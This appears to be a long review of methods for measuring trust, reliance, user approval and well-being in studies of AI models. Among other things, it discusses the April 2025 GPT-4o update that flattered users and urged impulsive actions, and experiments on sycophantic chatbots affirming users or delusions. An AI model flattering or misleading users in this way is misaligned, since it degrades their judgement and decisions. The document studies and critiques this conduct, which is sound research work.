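Trust is an attitude towards a system, and questionnaires define it differently. The instruments listed in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) cover qualities as different as competence, integrity, emotional validation and "symbolic bonding". A study of health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), averages 11 items into a general trust score, but calculates "relative trust" as how comfortable people would feel with a language model minus how comfortable they would feel with a search engine. Two studies can therefore both report that trust rose while measuring different things. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) adds that many of these scales have not been validated in the way described above, with large and independent samples.

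Even when researchers measure a rise in trust well, they cannot interpret it without knowing how accurate the assistant is, because the rise could correct users' underestimate of the assistant or worsen an overestimate.

Questions about intentions come closer to conduct, and researchers can ask them about situations that would be hard to stage. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. They first used a questionnaire to find out which values each person ranked higher, then built three AI advisers for that person:

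- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and justified it by those values.
- One recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about.
- One appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

When participants chose which adviser to ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option, and about 30% went to each of the others. This preference was weaker when they considered the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% for a consultation to 38% if the adviser would act on their behalf.

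An evaluation that equated alignment with recommending the user's preferred option would have marked down the most popular adviser. However, the "opposite" option was defined against the choice implied by the values questionnaire, which may not be the choice the participant would have made. The choices were also hypothetical, and people who say in a survey that they would not let an AI system act for them might agree to it when they are busy.

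### Changes of belief

Researchers measure a change of belief by asking the same question before and after people receive advice. For numerical answers they often calculate the weight of advice,

(final answer - first answer) / (advice - first answer).

Someone who puts a risk at 40%, hears 80% from the AI and settles on 60% has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight would be the same whether the true figure was 80% and the AI had informed them, or 30% and the AI had misled them. It therefore supports a claim about honesty only when researchers know the true figure. They also need a comparison group that receives no advice, since people sometimes revise an estimate simply because they are asked again.

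A personal decision may have no correct answer. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (*LLMs as Oracles*, 2026) had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about, and asked them before and after which way they were leaning. A shift in such answers is at most evidence of influence. Whether the influence was good depends on what the person wanted from the conversation and how the decision turns out.

### Reliance when there is a right answer

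Reliance is acting on an AI system's output. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Suppose Ann and Ben each judge 100 statements true or false with help from an AI that is right about 80 of them. They reject its advice when they give the opposite answer.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 4 | 16 |
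| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 4/20 = 20% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | 4/80 = 5% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Correct final answers | 92 | 68 |

Suppose Ann and Ben each judge 100 statements with advice from an AI that is right about 80 of them. Both accept 80% of the advice, but Ann mostly accepts it when it is right, whereas Ben accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. Ben would have got more statements right, 80 in total, by accepting everything. As *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out, a given acceptance rate is compatible with a range of accuracies, in this case from 60 correct answers to 100.

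Accepting advice is also not the same as being influenced by it, because people may have reached the same answer already. To separate the two, researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice. Suppose Ann had done this:

- When the AI was right, her first answer was also right 64 times and wrong 16 times. She corrected 12 of those 16 mistakes.
- When the AI was wrong, her first answer was right 17 times and wrong 3 times. She gave up a right answer once.

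Ann therefore accepted the AI's advice 80 times but changed her answer only 13 times. In the other 67 cases, she and the AI already agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred from such cases. Leaving them out gives two new measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of her mistakes that she corrected when the AI was right, 12 of 16, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she kept when the AI was wrong, 16 of 17, or 94%.

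The choice of measure can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. By the first count, Ann over-relies more than she under-relies (20% against 5%). By the second, she is misled in only 6% of the cases where that could happen and ignores 25% of the corrections she needs. A designer who saw only the first pair of figures might add warnings, although Ann needs a reason to take good advice more seriously.

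Researchers have no agreed standard for measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured this. Ten used the first way of counting, ten used the second, and two used a third scheme that classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental. Over-reliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

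Twenty of the 22 experiments included a design in which people answered before seeing the advice. This makes the second count possible, but people don't usually use chatbots this way, and committing to an answer first may make them more critical of the advice. Twenty experiments also relied on people without special expertise in the task, so the rates may not apply to experts such as doctors or engineers.

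### Open-ended text and personal advice

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to move to another city for a job. It gives arguments for both sides and leans towards staying. She finds its point about her friends persuasive, asks several more questions, and moves anyway. It is hard to say whether she relied on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to explain why the usual measures of reliance fail for language models. People can accept part of a reply and reject the rest, and influence can build up over a conversation with no single moment of decision. Nobody can say whether staying was the right advice, either, so the rows of Ann and Ben's table can't be filled in for her.

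For written work, one proposed measure is edit distance, or how much of the AI's text a person changes. Another method is to plant errors in the AI's answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 people to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot that supplied plausible misinformation. They scored over-reliance by how much of the misinformation reached the finished work. Participants who over-relied tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole sections. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it, and then accepted it.

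Planting errors in a chatbot's answers lets researchers score participants' responses, because they know exactly what is wrong. The method is less useful for estimating how common over-reliance is, because the study's setup can encourage it. Liu and colleagues, for example, told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it. It is also unclear what would count as a planted error in advice about whether to end a relationship.

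Researchers can also look for signs that users check the assistant's claims. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 98,007 real conversations. Where the assistant had made a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support or disputed it in 28.7% of their replies. In the other 71.3%, the assistant may have been right, or the user may have verified the answer in another tab without mentioning it, so this figure is not an over-reliance rate. Public collections of conversations may also be unrepresentative. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), conversations that 300 people donated from their own accounts averaged 6.0 turns, against 1.7 in WildChat, one of the two collections Biswas and Lin used.

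For personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by its outcome. Users would count as over-relying if they followed the model's advice and didn't get the result they wanted, which researchers might have to check days or weeks later. This ties the measure to something users care about. But sound advice sometimes turns out badly, so the measure works better for comparing randomly assigned groups than for deciding whether a particular user relied too much.

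### What people report and what they do

Asking people about trust in a questionnaire is much easier than observing their reliance, but *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of research on automation, found that the average correlation between the two was quite low. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it.

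Evidence on whether trust scores predict reliance on AI advice is mixed. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people with higher trust scores followed the AI's recommendations more often overall (a correlation of 0.425). But the paper reports negative correlations within each of three conditions, two of them statistically significant, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how trust and reliance are related among people using the same version. A later paper, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), gives the same figures but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance". A reader who saw only that label could easily think the score measured behaviour, when it measures an attitude.

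Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, set out to change both. Their interface splits an AI answer into separate claims and marks those that the source papers do not support. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source links. The measure of reliance was

1 - (word changes between draft and final text) / (number of words in the longer text),

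leaving out common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing of substance.

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with source links (means of 3.68 and 4.22 out of 7, p = 0.015, d = 0.44). Their reliance on it, measured as the share of its text they kept, did not differ significantly (means of 0.75 and 0.73, p = 0.313). Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in the limited time took attention away from editing.

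This is good evidence that lower trust doesn't guarantee less reliance, but it doesn't show that PaperTrail had no effect on reliance. With 26 people, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.55 standard deviations. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing through without using the tools, and those people may have been the most reliant. Edit distance can also misjudge reliance, because a participant who carefully checked a draft and found nothing wrong would get the maximum reliance score, while one who polished the style without checking any claims would appear less reliant.

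People's accounts of their own behaviour can be wrong as well. Cheng and colleagues built a tool that let 52 people analyse their ChatGPT or Claude histories and share the results without sharing the text. A language model sorted 140,834 messages, distinguishing personal questions that asked the AI for a verdict, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", from those that asked for help reaching one, such as a request for ways to identify fitness goals.

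Before seeing the results, participants ranked how often they used AI in each of eight roles. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. "Decision-maker", in which the user asks the AI to choose a course of action, came third in the self-reports but first in the logs. Participants were more likely to underestimate their use of roles in which the AI supplies the judgement or the words. When such a role was among a person's three most common, that person ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for roles in which the AI only assists.

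Some of this discrepancy may come from the labels. Two human annotators agreed with the language model's labels on 72% and 74% of a sample of messages, and participants may have understood the roles differently. Almost all participants accepted the analysis as accurate, though only after seeing it. The study also recorded what people asked, but not whether they followed the answer. Asked to name one change they would make, 19 of the 52 participants said they would ask for fewer verdicts, but nobody checked whether they did.

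Research on phones points the same way. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time came within 5% of the logged figure. Better questions may help. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 495 adolescents used social media for an average of 1.64 hours according to a tracking app. Their estimates for the past year averaged 1.44 hours, but those they gave after the tracking period averaged 1.63. (A matching average can still conceal large individual errors in both directions.)

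### Money, performance and well-being

Researchers can attach money to a choice by paying a bonus for right answers or by letting participants stake part of their payment on the AI's recommendation. Participants are then less likely to follow the advice just to please the experimenter, so tests of manipulation often use such tasks. The choice shows that the AI harmed someone only if the researchers know which option was better, and how people treat a small bonus is a poor guide to how they treat their savings. Stakes can also change the behaviour under study. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a right answer is worth the effort of checking, so a study without stakes may make over-reliance look more common than it is.

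Task performance is the natural test of a claim that an assistant helps people. In the medical advice trial, researchers measured it by scoring the conditions and courses of action that participants chose. In the invented example, Ann got 81 statements right alone and 92 with the AI, more than the AI's own 80. But a person who accepted every recommendation would score 80 without using any judgement, and would score 95 with a model that was right 95% of the time. Performance can therefore improve while users become less able to spot a mistake. Researchers also have to measure performance directly, because software developers have misjudged whether AI made them faster.

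Well-being scales come closest to measuring whether an assistant leaves people better off, but well-being has several parts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. A user could become less lonely and more dependent at the same time, and averaging the two scores would hide both changes.

Results can also depend on when well-being is measured. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot improved how people felt at that moment, but left open whether the improvement lasts. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking models, people felt about 2.5 percentage points better during conversations with those models, but the models did not benefit their longer-term well-being. Surveying users only at the end of each chat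 would have shown the improvement but not the lack of a lasting benefit.

When researchers wait longer to follow up, more participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. If those who felt worst were the least likely to return, average well-being would appear to improve even if no individual's had. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it depends on assumptions about why people left. Because they did not assign anyone to use a companion, the link they found between sustained companionship and lower well-being could also partly reflect unhappy people seeking company.

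## Does users' approval show that a system serves them?

Well-being surveys take weeks or months, but a user can click thumbs-up within seconds of reading a reply. Companies therefore know much more about whether people like their assistants than about whether the assistants do them any good. They also use approval to train models and to choose which version to release. In April 2025, OpenAI did both and had to withdraw the resulting model within days.

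### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains and reviews new versions of its models. During training, the model writes replies to prompts, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether the replies are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The weight given to each signal matters because a model can improve on one at the expense of another.

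The April update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies, but it did not isolate the clicks' effect.

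Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, though none of those it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. It judges such tests by clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers, who talk to each model to catch what the metrics miss, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the update.

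The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test may have been sound as an experiment. Random assignment can show that a new version makes users click thumbs-up more often, and OpenAI's account gives no reason to doubt that users liked the update. The mistake was to infer that the update therefore behaved well towards them. That inference assumes that whatever made people like the new version more was also good for them, which the test did not examine. The assumption was especially doubtful because OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of clicks,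 so more thumbs-ups could confirm that the training had worked without showing that it was a good idea.

A toy model shows how the premise can hold for a long time and then fail. Let h be how helpful a reply is and a how agreeable it is, and suppose that

rating = h + a,  benefit = h - 0.5a.

When versions differ mainly in *h*, the one with the higher rating is also more beneficial. Ratings stop being a good guide to benefit once training begins to change *a*. For example, an update that raises *h* by 1 and *a* by 4 raises the rating by 5 but lowers the benefit by 1.

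OpenAI's remedies mostly concern what can stop a release. The company promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test is favourable and the only evidence against the model is a proxy measure or a tester's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

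Long-term satisfaction is a better target than clicks, but a company that measures it by counting returning users cannot distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones. Cheng et al. (2026) found that sycophantic AI increased people's desire to keep using the model.

### Approval of potentially harmful conversations

OpenAI's account contains no figures from the A/B test. For numbers, the best source is an analysis of Claude conversations by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?* They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal what someone's values are, so the researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. It takes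 three forms:

- Reality distortion potential is severe if the AI confirms a delusion, for example that the government is plotting against the user.
- Value judgement distortion potential is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- Action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on a four-level scale from none to severe. Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any form was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. (The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a scale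 with only four levels.)

To study approval, the researchers applied the same ratings to 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the clicks were thumbs-ups. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for each of the three forms.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs in the text that the harm had occurred. Ratings were still above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs with the AI's help, but well below it when the AI appeared to have distorted their value judgements or actions. Some users in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately.

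Anthropic reports that users tend to rate such conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them. But the instructions for identifying distorted actions required the user to express regret and attribute the action to the AI, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Someone who sent a similar message and was happy with the result would not have counted. The finding therefore does not show that people generally think less of AI advice once they have followed it.

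Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody rated an alternative reply, which weakens the comparison with the baseline. A user who approved of a flattering answer might have approved just as much of a frank one. The users who click are also self-selected, and each click applies to a whole conversation. The researchers did find the same pattern in every topic area, so it is probably not just a difference between coding and personal conversations.

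Timing could also explain part of the gap. The monthly share of thumbs-ups rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when ratings were high. Even if users had rated these conversations the same as others in the same month, their share of thumbs-ups could have been as much as four percentage points above the average for the whole period.

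The analysis is nonetheless evidence against the idea that users will notice and penalise such behaviour by themselves. If they did, these conversations should have received fewer thumbs-ups than average.

### Affirming and challenging chatbots

An experiment can provide the comparison that usage data lack. Hall and Hart published one in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. The question in its title is whether AI encourages lax thinking or people's preference for validation makes AI do so. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes the design and the direction of the results but not the size of the effects.

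The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the affirming chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot reported learning more and wrote longer messages that developed their own thoughts in more depth. The default chatbot resembled the affirming one in how much people liked it, how much they enjoyed the conversation and how deeply they engaged with the problem.

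This is direct evidence that users' answers to two reasonable questions can favour opposite systems. It is weaker evidence that the challenging chatbot was better for them. Participants judged their own learning, and someone who has just had an argument may feel that they learned something whether or not they did. The longer messages were observed rather than self-reported, but people also write more when defending themselves. As Lee points out, the study did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and it covered one conversation on one kind of problem.

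The result for the default chatbot suggests that a company comparing its current model with a more challenging one would probably keep the current one if it measured only how much users liked each model and how willing they were to return. Hall and Hart lean towards the view that chatbots have become agreeable because people prefer validation. Their experiment is consistent with this view, but they did not observe any training. The personalisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues provides better support, because fine-tuning on people's preferences made models more sycophantic.

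### When is approval informative?

Approval is good evidence of benefit when people can observe the benefit before they rate the reply. A programmer who asks for a function can run it and see whether it works. Someone who asks whether to leave her husband won't know for months how the advice turned out, and she will never know how a different answer would have. She may also be asking because she doesn't trust her own judgement, but she has to use that judgement to rate the reply.

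In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. They gave both similarly high ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and mostly did not notice the difference in sycophancy. Some who noticed that the replies differed attributed this to formatting or to how they had worded their questions. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had diagnosed overfitting (a model learning its training examples too closely). The diagnosis was correct, but the participant still believed that overfitting was not the problem.

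Users can also approve of a reply for reasons that have little to do with how good its advice is. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 54.6% of people given a choice between systems chose the sycophantic one, because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood rather than because its advice was more useful.

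Approval is therefore least informative about personal advice, where a mistake can have serious consequences. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, of whom 449 had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those 449, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on the AI's advice.

Ratings still have some use. Complaints seem to be more informative than praise, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Being pleased with a conversation is also a benefit in itself, though often a small one.

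### By whose standard is a user worse off?

Developers can make chatbots less agreeable. In a Georgia Tech study that Lee cites, instructing models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%, across 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models. It is harder to say how far developers should go when users like the agreeable version.

Someone who claims that a chatbot is bad for people who like it needs a theory of what is good for them, and philosophers usually distinguish three kinds. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was unfair to his sister, and it wrongly tells him that he was not.

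- For a hedonist, what matters is how good or bad his experiences are. The reassurance counts in the chatbot's favour, and a long estrangement from his sister would count against it.
- On a desire theory, what matters is whether he gets what he wants. If he wanted to know the truth, the chatbot failed him even if he never finds out. If he wanted comfort, it may have succeeded.
- On an objective-list theory, things such as knowledge and friendship are good for him whether or not he wants them. This makes it easiest to condemn the chatbot, but hardest to justify the verdict to a user who disagrees.

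Users also disagree about whether an assistant's validation helps them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who valued ChatGPT's validation as accessible support, and others who found its feedback meaningless because it would validate any position. Some users lost motivation when they realised their confidence rested on flattery. A developer who makes the assistant blunter for everyone helps some of these users but leaves others worse off.

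Sharma and colleagues take each person's own values as their standard, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. They argue that an AI which replaces a user's value judgements with its own, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them. Their standard therefore rules out forced frankness as well as flattery, but it is hard to apply to a transcript, as one of their examples shows. A user who is tired, overwhelmed and has not eaten by early afternoon asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating, but hands the decision back to the user. The researchers' grader classified the first reply as supporting disempowerment. A preference model, which scores replies by how much people would be expected to prefer them, gave the first reply 0.838 and the second -0.139.

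The preference model was not obviously wrong. A hungry person asked for a decision about lunch and got a sensible one. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that high ratings could reflect a "robust human desire to defer", and that deferring to someone is not always harmful. Across 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. The preference model was therefore neither encouraging Claude to give such replies nor discouraging it.

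A developer can often criticise approval without choosing between theories of welfare, because the user's own later judgement contradicts it. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages had changed their own minds, so siding with their considered view over their first reaction is hardly paternalistic. Users who adopted false beliefs are a harder case, since most of them expressed no regret, but they would probably still accept truth as a standard. Someone who believes that his neighbours are spying on him would not want to believe it if it were false. The case for overriding approval is weakest for value judgements on which a person never changes their mind, because neither argument applies.

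### Ratings given later, or with more information

One compromise is to keep asking users, but to ask them later. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a frank or a flattering adviser. Immediately afterwards, users rate the flattering adviser 80 out of 100 on average and the frank one 70. A month later, the averages are 64 and 69. The reversal would be good evidence that first impressions of the two advisers were wrong by the users' own standards.

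However, delayed ratings can be out of date by the time they are collected. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so a three-month follow-up would often assess a version that users no longer had.

A more serious problem is that the conversation may change the standard by which people judge it. If a chatbot convinces a man that his sister is manipulative, he may be even more grateful a month later, especially if he has stopped speaking to her. Waiting to ask him does not help if he never encounters evidence against the belief.

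Researchers could deal with this by giving people more information before asking them to rate the advice again. In a task with a correct answer, they can reveal it. In a quarrel, they could show the man his sister's account, or let him compare the reply he received with the one from the other condition. This comparison would also supply the alternative missing from the Claude data. But people who know how things turned out may blame an adviser for not foreseeing what nobody could have known. The researchers also have to decide which information is relevant, which reintroduces some of their own judgement.

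Another option is to ask people what they want before the conversation starts. OpenAI has promised a choice of default personalities, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users periodically. Someone who asks for criticism in advance does so before hearing how pleasant the alternative is. But advance choices can also conflict with later ratings. *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four studies in which people chose an empathetic response from a human over one from ChatGPT 57% to 62% of the time, while people who said they preferred human responses rated the AI's as more empathetic. A company could cite either result as evidence of what users prefer.

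Users' advance choices seem a reasonable basis for setting an assistant's tone, including whether it starts with comfort or criticism, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether it tells the truth, since few people would knowingly ask to be misled about their own family. A study of whether the assistant serves its users could therefore let participants choose the tone, randomise how frank the advice is, and collect ratings immediately and a month later. It should also include at least one outcome that doesn't rely on the user's judgement, which the chatbot may have influenced, such as whether the user's sister thinks she and the user are getting on better.

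## How can an experiment isolate one AI behaviour?

To randomise how frank an assistant is, researchers need a frank version and a flattering version that are alike in every other respect. This is difficult with a generative model, because an instruction to be franker may also make the replies longer, colder or more accurate. Participants respond to all of these changes at once, so if they do better with the frank version, frankness may not be the reason.

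### Four ways to produce a behaviour

Researchers have the tightest control in a vignette experiment, where they can edit the two versions of a reply until they match in length and tone. But the experiment is less realistic, because participants don't talk with the AI and usually read about somebody else's problem. The result may also depend on the particular texts, especially if there are only a few.

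A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and the user doesn't see. It is the most common method because it is cheap and works in live conversation. However, instructions meant to change one behaviour can change others too. When Rehani and colleagues tested their sycophancy scale, the chatbot instructed to agree and flatter also scored higher on excitement than the challenging chatbot.

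Prompting alone may not make a model neutral. For their experiments on sycophancy and close relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues wanted a version of GPT-4o that neither agreed nor disagreed with users. Without any instruction to take sides, the model still tended to affirm people, so they used a second call to a language model to remove validating language from each reply. The sycophantic version's replies did not go through this step, so the two versions could also have differed in polish or speed.

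Fine-tuning is the most realistic method, since companies shape their assistants similarly, but it can change any trait the training examples share. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning for warmth. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions, 11 points higher when users stated a mistaken belief, and 12.1 points higher when they also expressed emotion. A user study of these models would compare a warm, less accurate assistant with a cooler, more accurate one. Fine-tuning in the personalisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues also changed several traits at once.

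Steering acts on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers add a fixed vector to them:

h′ = h + λv,

where h is the original activation, v a direction associated with the behaviour, and λ the strength. A common way to find v is to average the activations on texts that show the behaviour and subtract the average on texts that do not.

The month-long trial of relationship-seeking models used steering, which lets researchers vary the strength of a behaviour by changing λ. If the effect grows as the behaviour gets stronger, an accident of wording in one prompt is a less likely explanation. But v also captures any other difference between the two sets of texts, such as informality, and a large λ can make the replies incoherent. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so researchers outside the company that made a model can steer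 it only if its weights are published.

### Checking what changed

With any of these methods, researchers need a manipulation check, a test that the conditions differed in the intended way and in nothing else that matters. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their models before the study, had a language model judge a sample of the conversations, and asked participants how much the AI had validated or challenged them. All three checks test whether the conditions differed as intended. To test whether they also differed in other ways, researchers need to measure length, accuracy, warmth and anything else that might affect the outcome separately. A scale with several parts can help, because a clean manipulation of agreement should change the agreement score but not the excitement score.

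If the versions differ in length, rewriting the prompts and running the trial with matched versions is better than adjusting for length in the analysis. The condition affects length, so adjusting for length can remove part of the real effect or introduce bias.

Participants' impressions are not always the right test of whether a manipulation worked, either. The novices working on machine-learning problems mostly overlooked the difference in sycophancy, but the manipulation may still have worked, since flattery may be most effective on people who do not recognise it.

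### Two vignette experiments and a live chat

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. Two used fixed replies and one used system prompts.

For the fixed replies, the researchers chose four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each, the top commenter judged the poster to be in the wrong, and GPT-4o gave the opposite verdict. One man, for example, had told his parents about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. The researchers used GPT-4o's answer, lightly edited, as the sycophantic reply. For comparison, they had GPT-4o write a reply in the same style using the commenter's arguments. The reply to the man was that he was in the wrong and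 that his actions were "poorly thought out".

Participants imagined being the poster, read one reply, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

Both vignette experiments varied a second factor alongside sycophancy and tested every combination of the two. In the first, each reply had two versions, one in a machine-like style and one in a warm, casual style, like a message from a close friend. In the second, all the replies were machine-like, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them. If people were responding to a friendly tone or deferring to a computer, the effect of sycophancy should have changed with the style or the supposed writer.

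For the live chat, the researchers recruited people who remembered a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving someone out of a party. Of 1,713 recruits, they turned away 881 who did not. The rest discussed their own conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds, under a system prompt that made it either sycophantic or not. The effects of sycophancy, in points on the 7-point scales and with 95% intervals, were:

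| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes, crossed with style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | -1.34 (-1.65 to -1.03) |
| Vignettes, crossed with source | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | -1.04 (-1.36 to -0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | -0.49 (-0.75 to -0.22) |

Neither style nor stated source made a significant difference to these two outcomes. A warm style could have changed the effect on feeling in the right by anything from -0.51 to +0.38 points, so it may have had some influence, but much less than the 2.07 points for sycophancy. People thought more highly of replies they believed came from a person, and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more. But the verdict affected their judgement of the dispute about as much when they believed it came from an AI.

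The effects were smaller in the live chat, by half for feeling in the right and by almost two thirds for repair compared with the first vignette study. The percentages that Cheng and colleagues report alongside these figures make it possible to work out roughly where the difference arose. People whom the AI affirmed rated themselves at about 5.3 in the first vignette study and 5.2 in the live chat. Those whom it criticised were at about 3.3 and 4.2. So on this measure the effect shrank almost entirely because criticism was associated with less self-blame in the live chat. (On willingness to repair, both groups moved toward the middle.)

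This could be because people resist criticism of their own conduct more than criticism of a character they are playing. The live-chat participants may also have been less clearly in the wrong, because the researchers chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts for the chat, partly to avoid distressing anyone, whereas the forum's readers had judged the posters in the vignettes to be at fault. The experiments changed the format, the person concerned and the kind of conflict at once, so they cannot show which of these mattered.

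### What was sycophancy compared with?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the instructions for the live chat in an earlier version of the paper, which had the same title. The sycophantic model was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the comparison model to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were told to be polite and empathic, and to suggest an action only if the user asked about one. The prompts are otherwise almost identical, which is good experimental practice, but the comparison model sided against every user, whatever the user had done.

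The live chat therefore shows that people felt more in the right after an AI took their side than after an AI took the other side. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that sycophantic AI "decreases" prosocial intentions, and a decrease needs a baseline. Let A, N and C be the average ratings after an affirming, a neutral and a critical conversation. Then

A - C = (A - N) + (N - C).

Cheng and colleagues estimated the left-hand side at 1.03 points for feeling in the right, but they could not separate how much affirmation adds from how much criticism takes away. They acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

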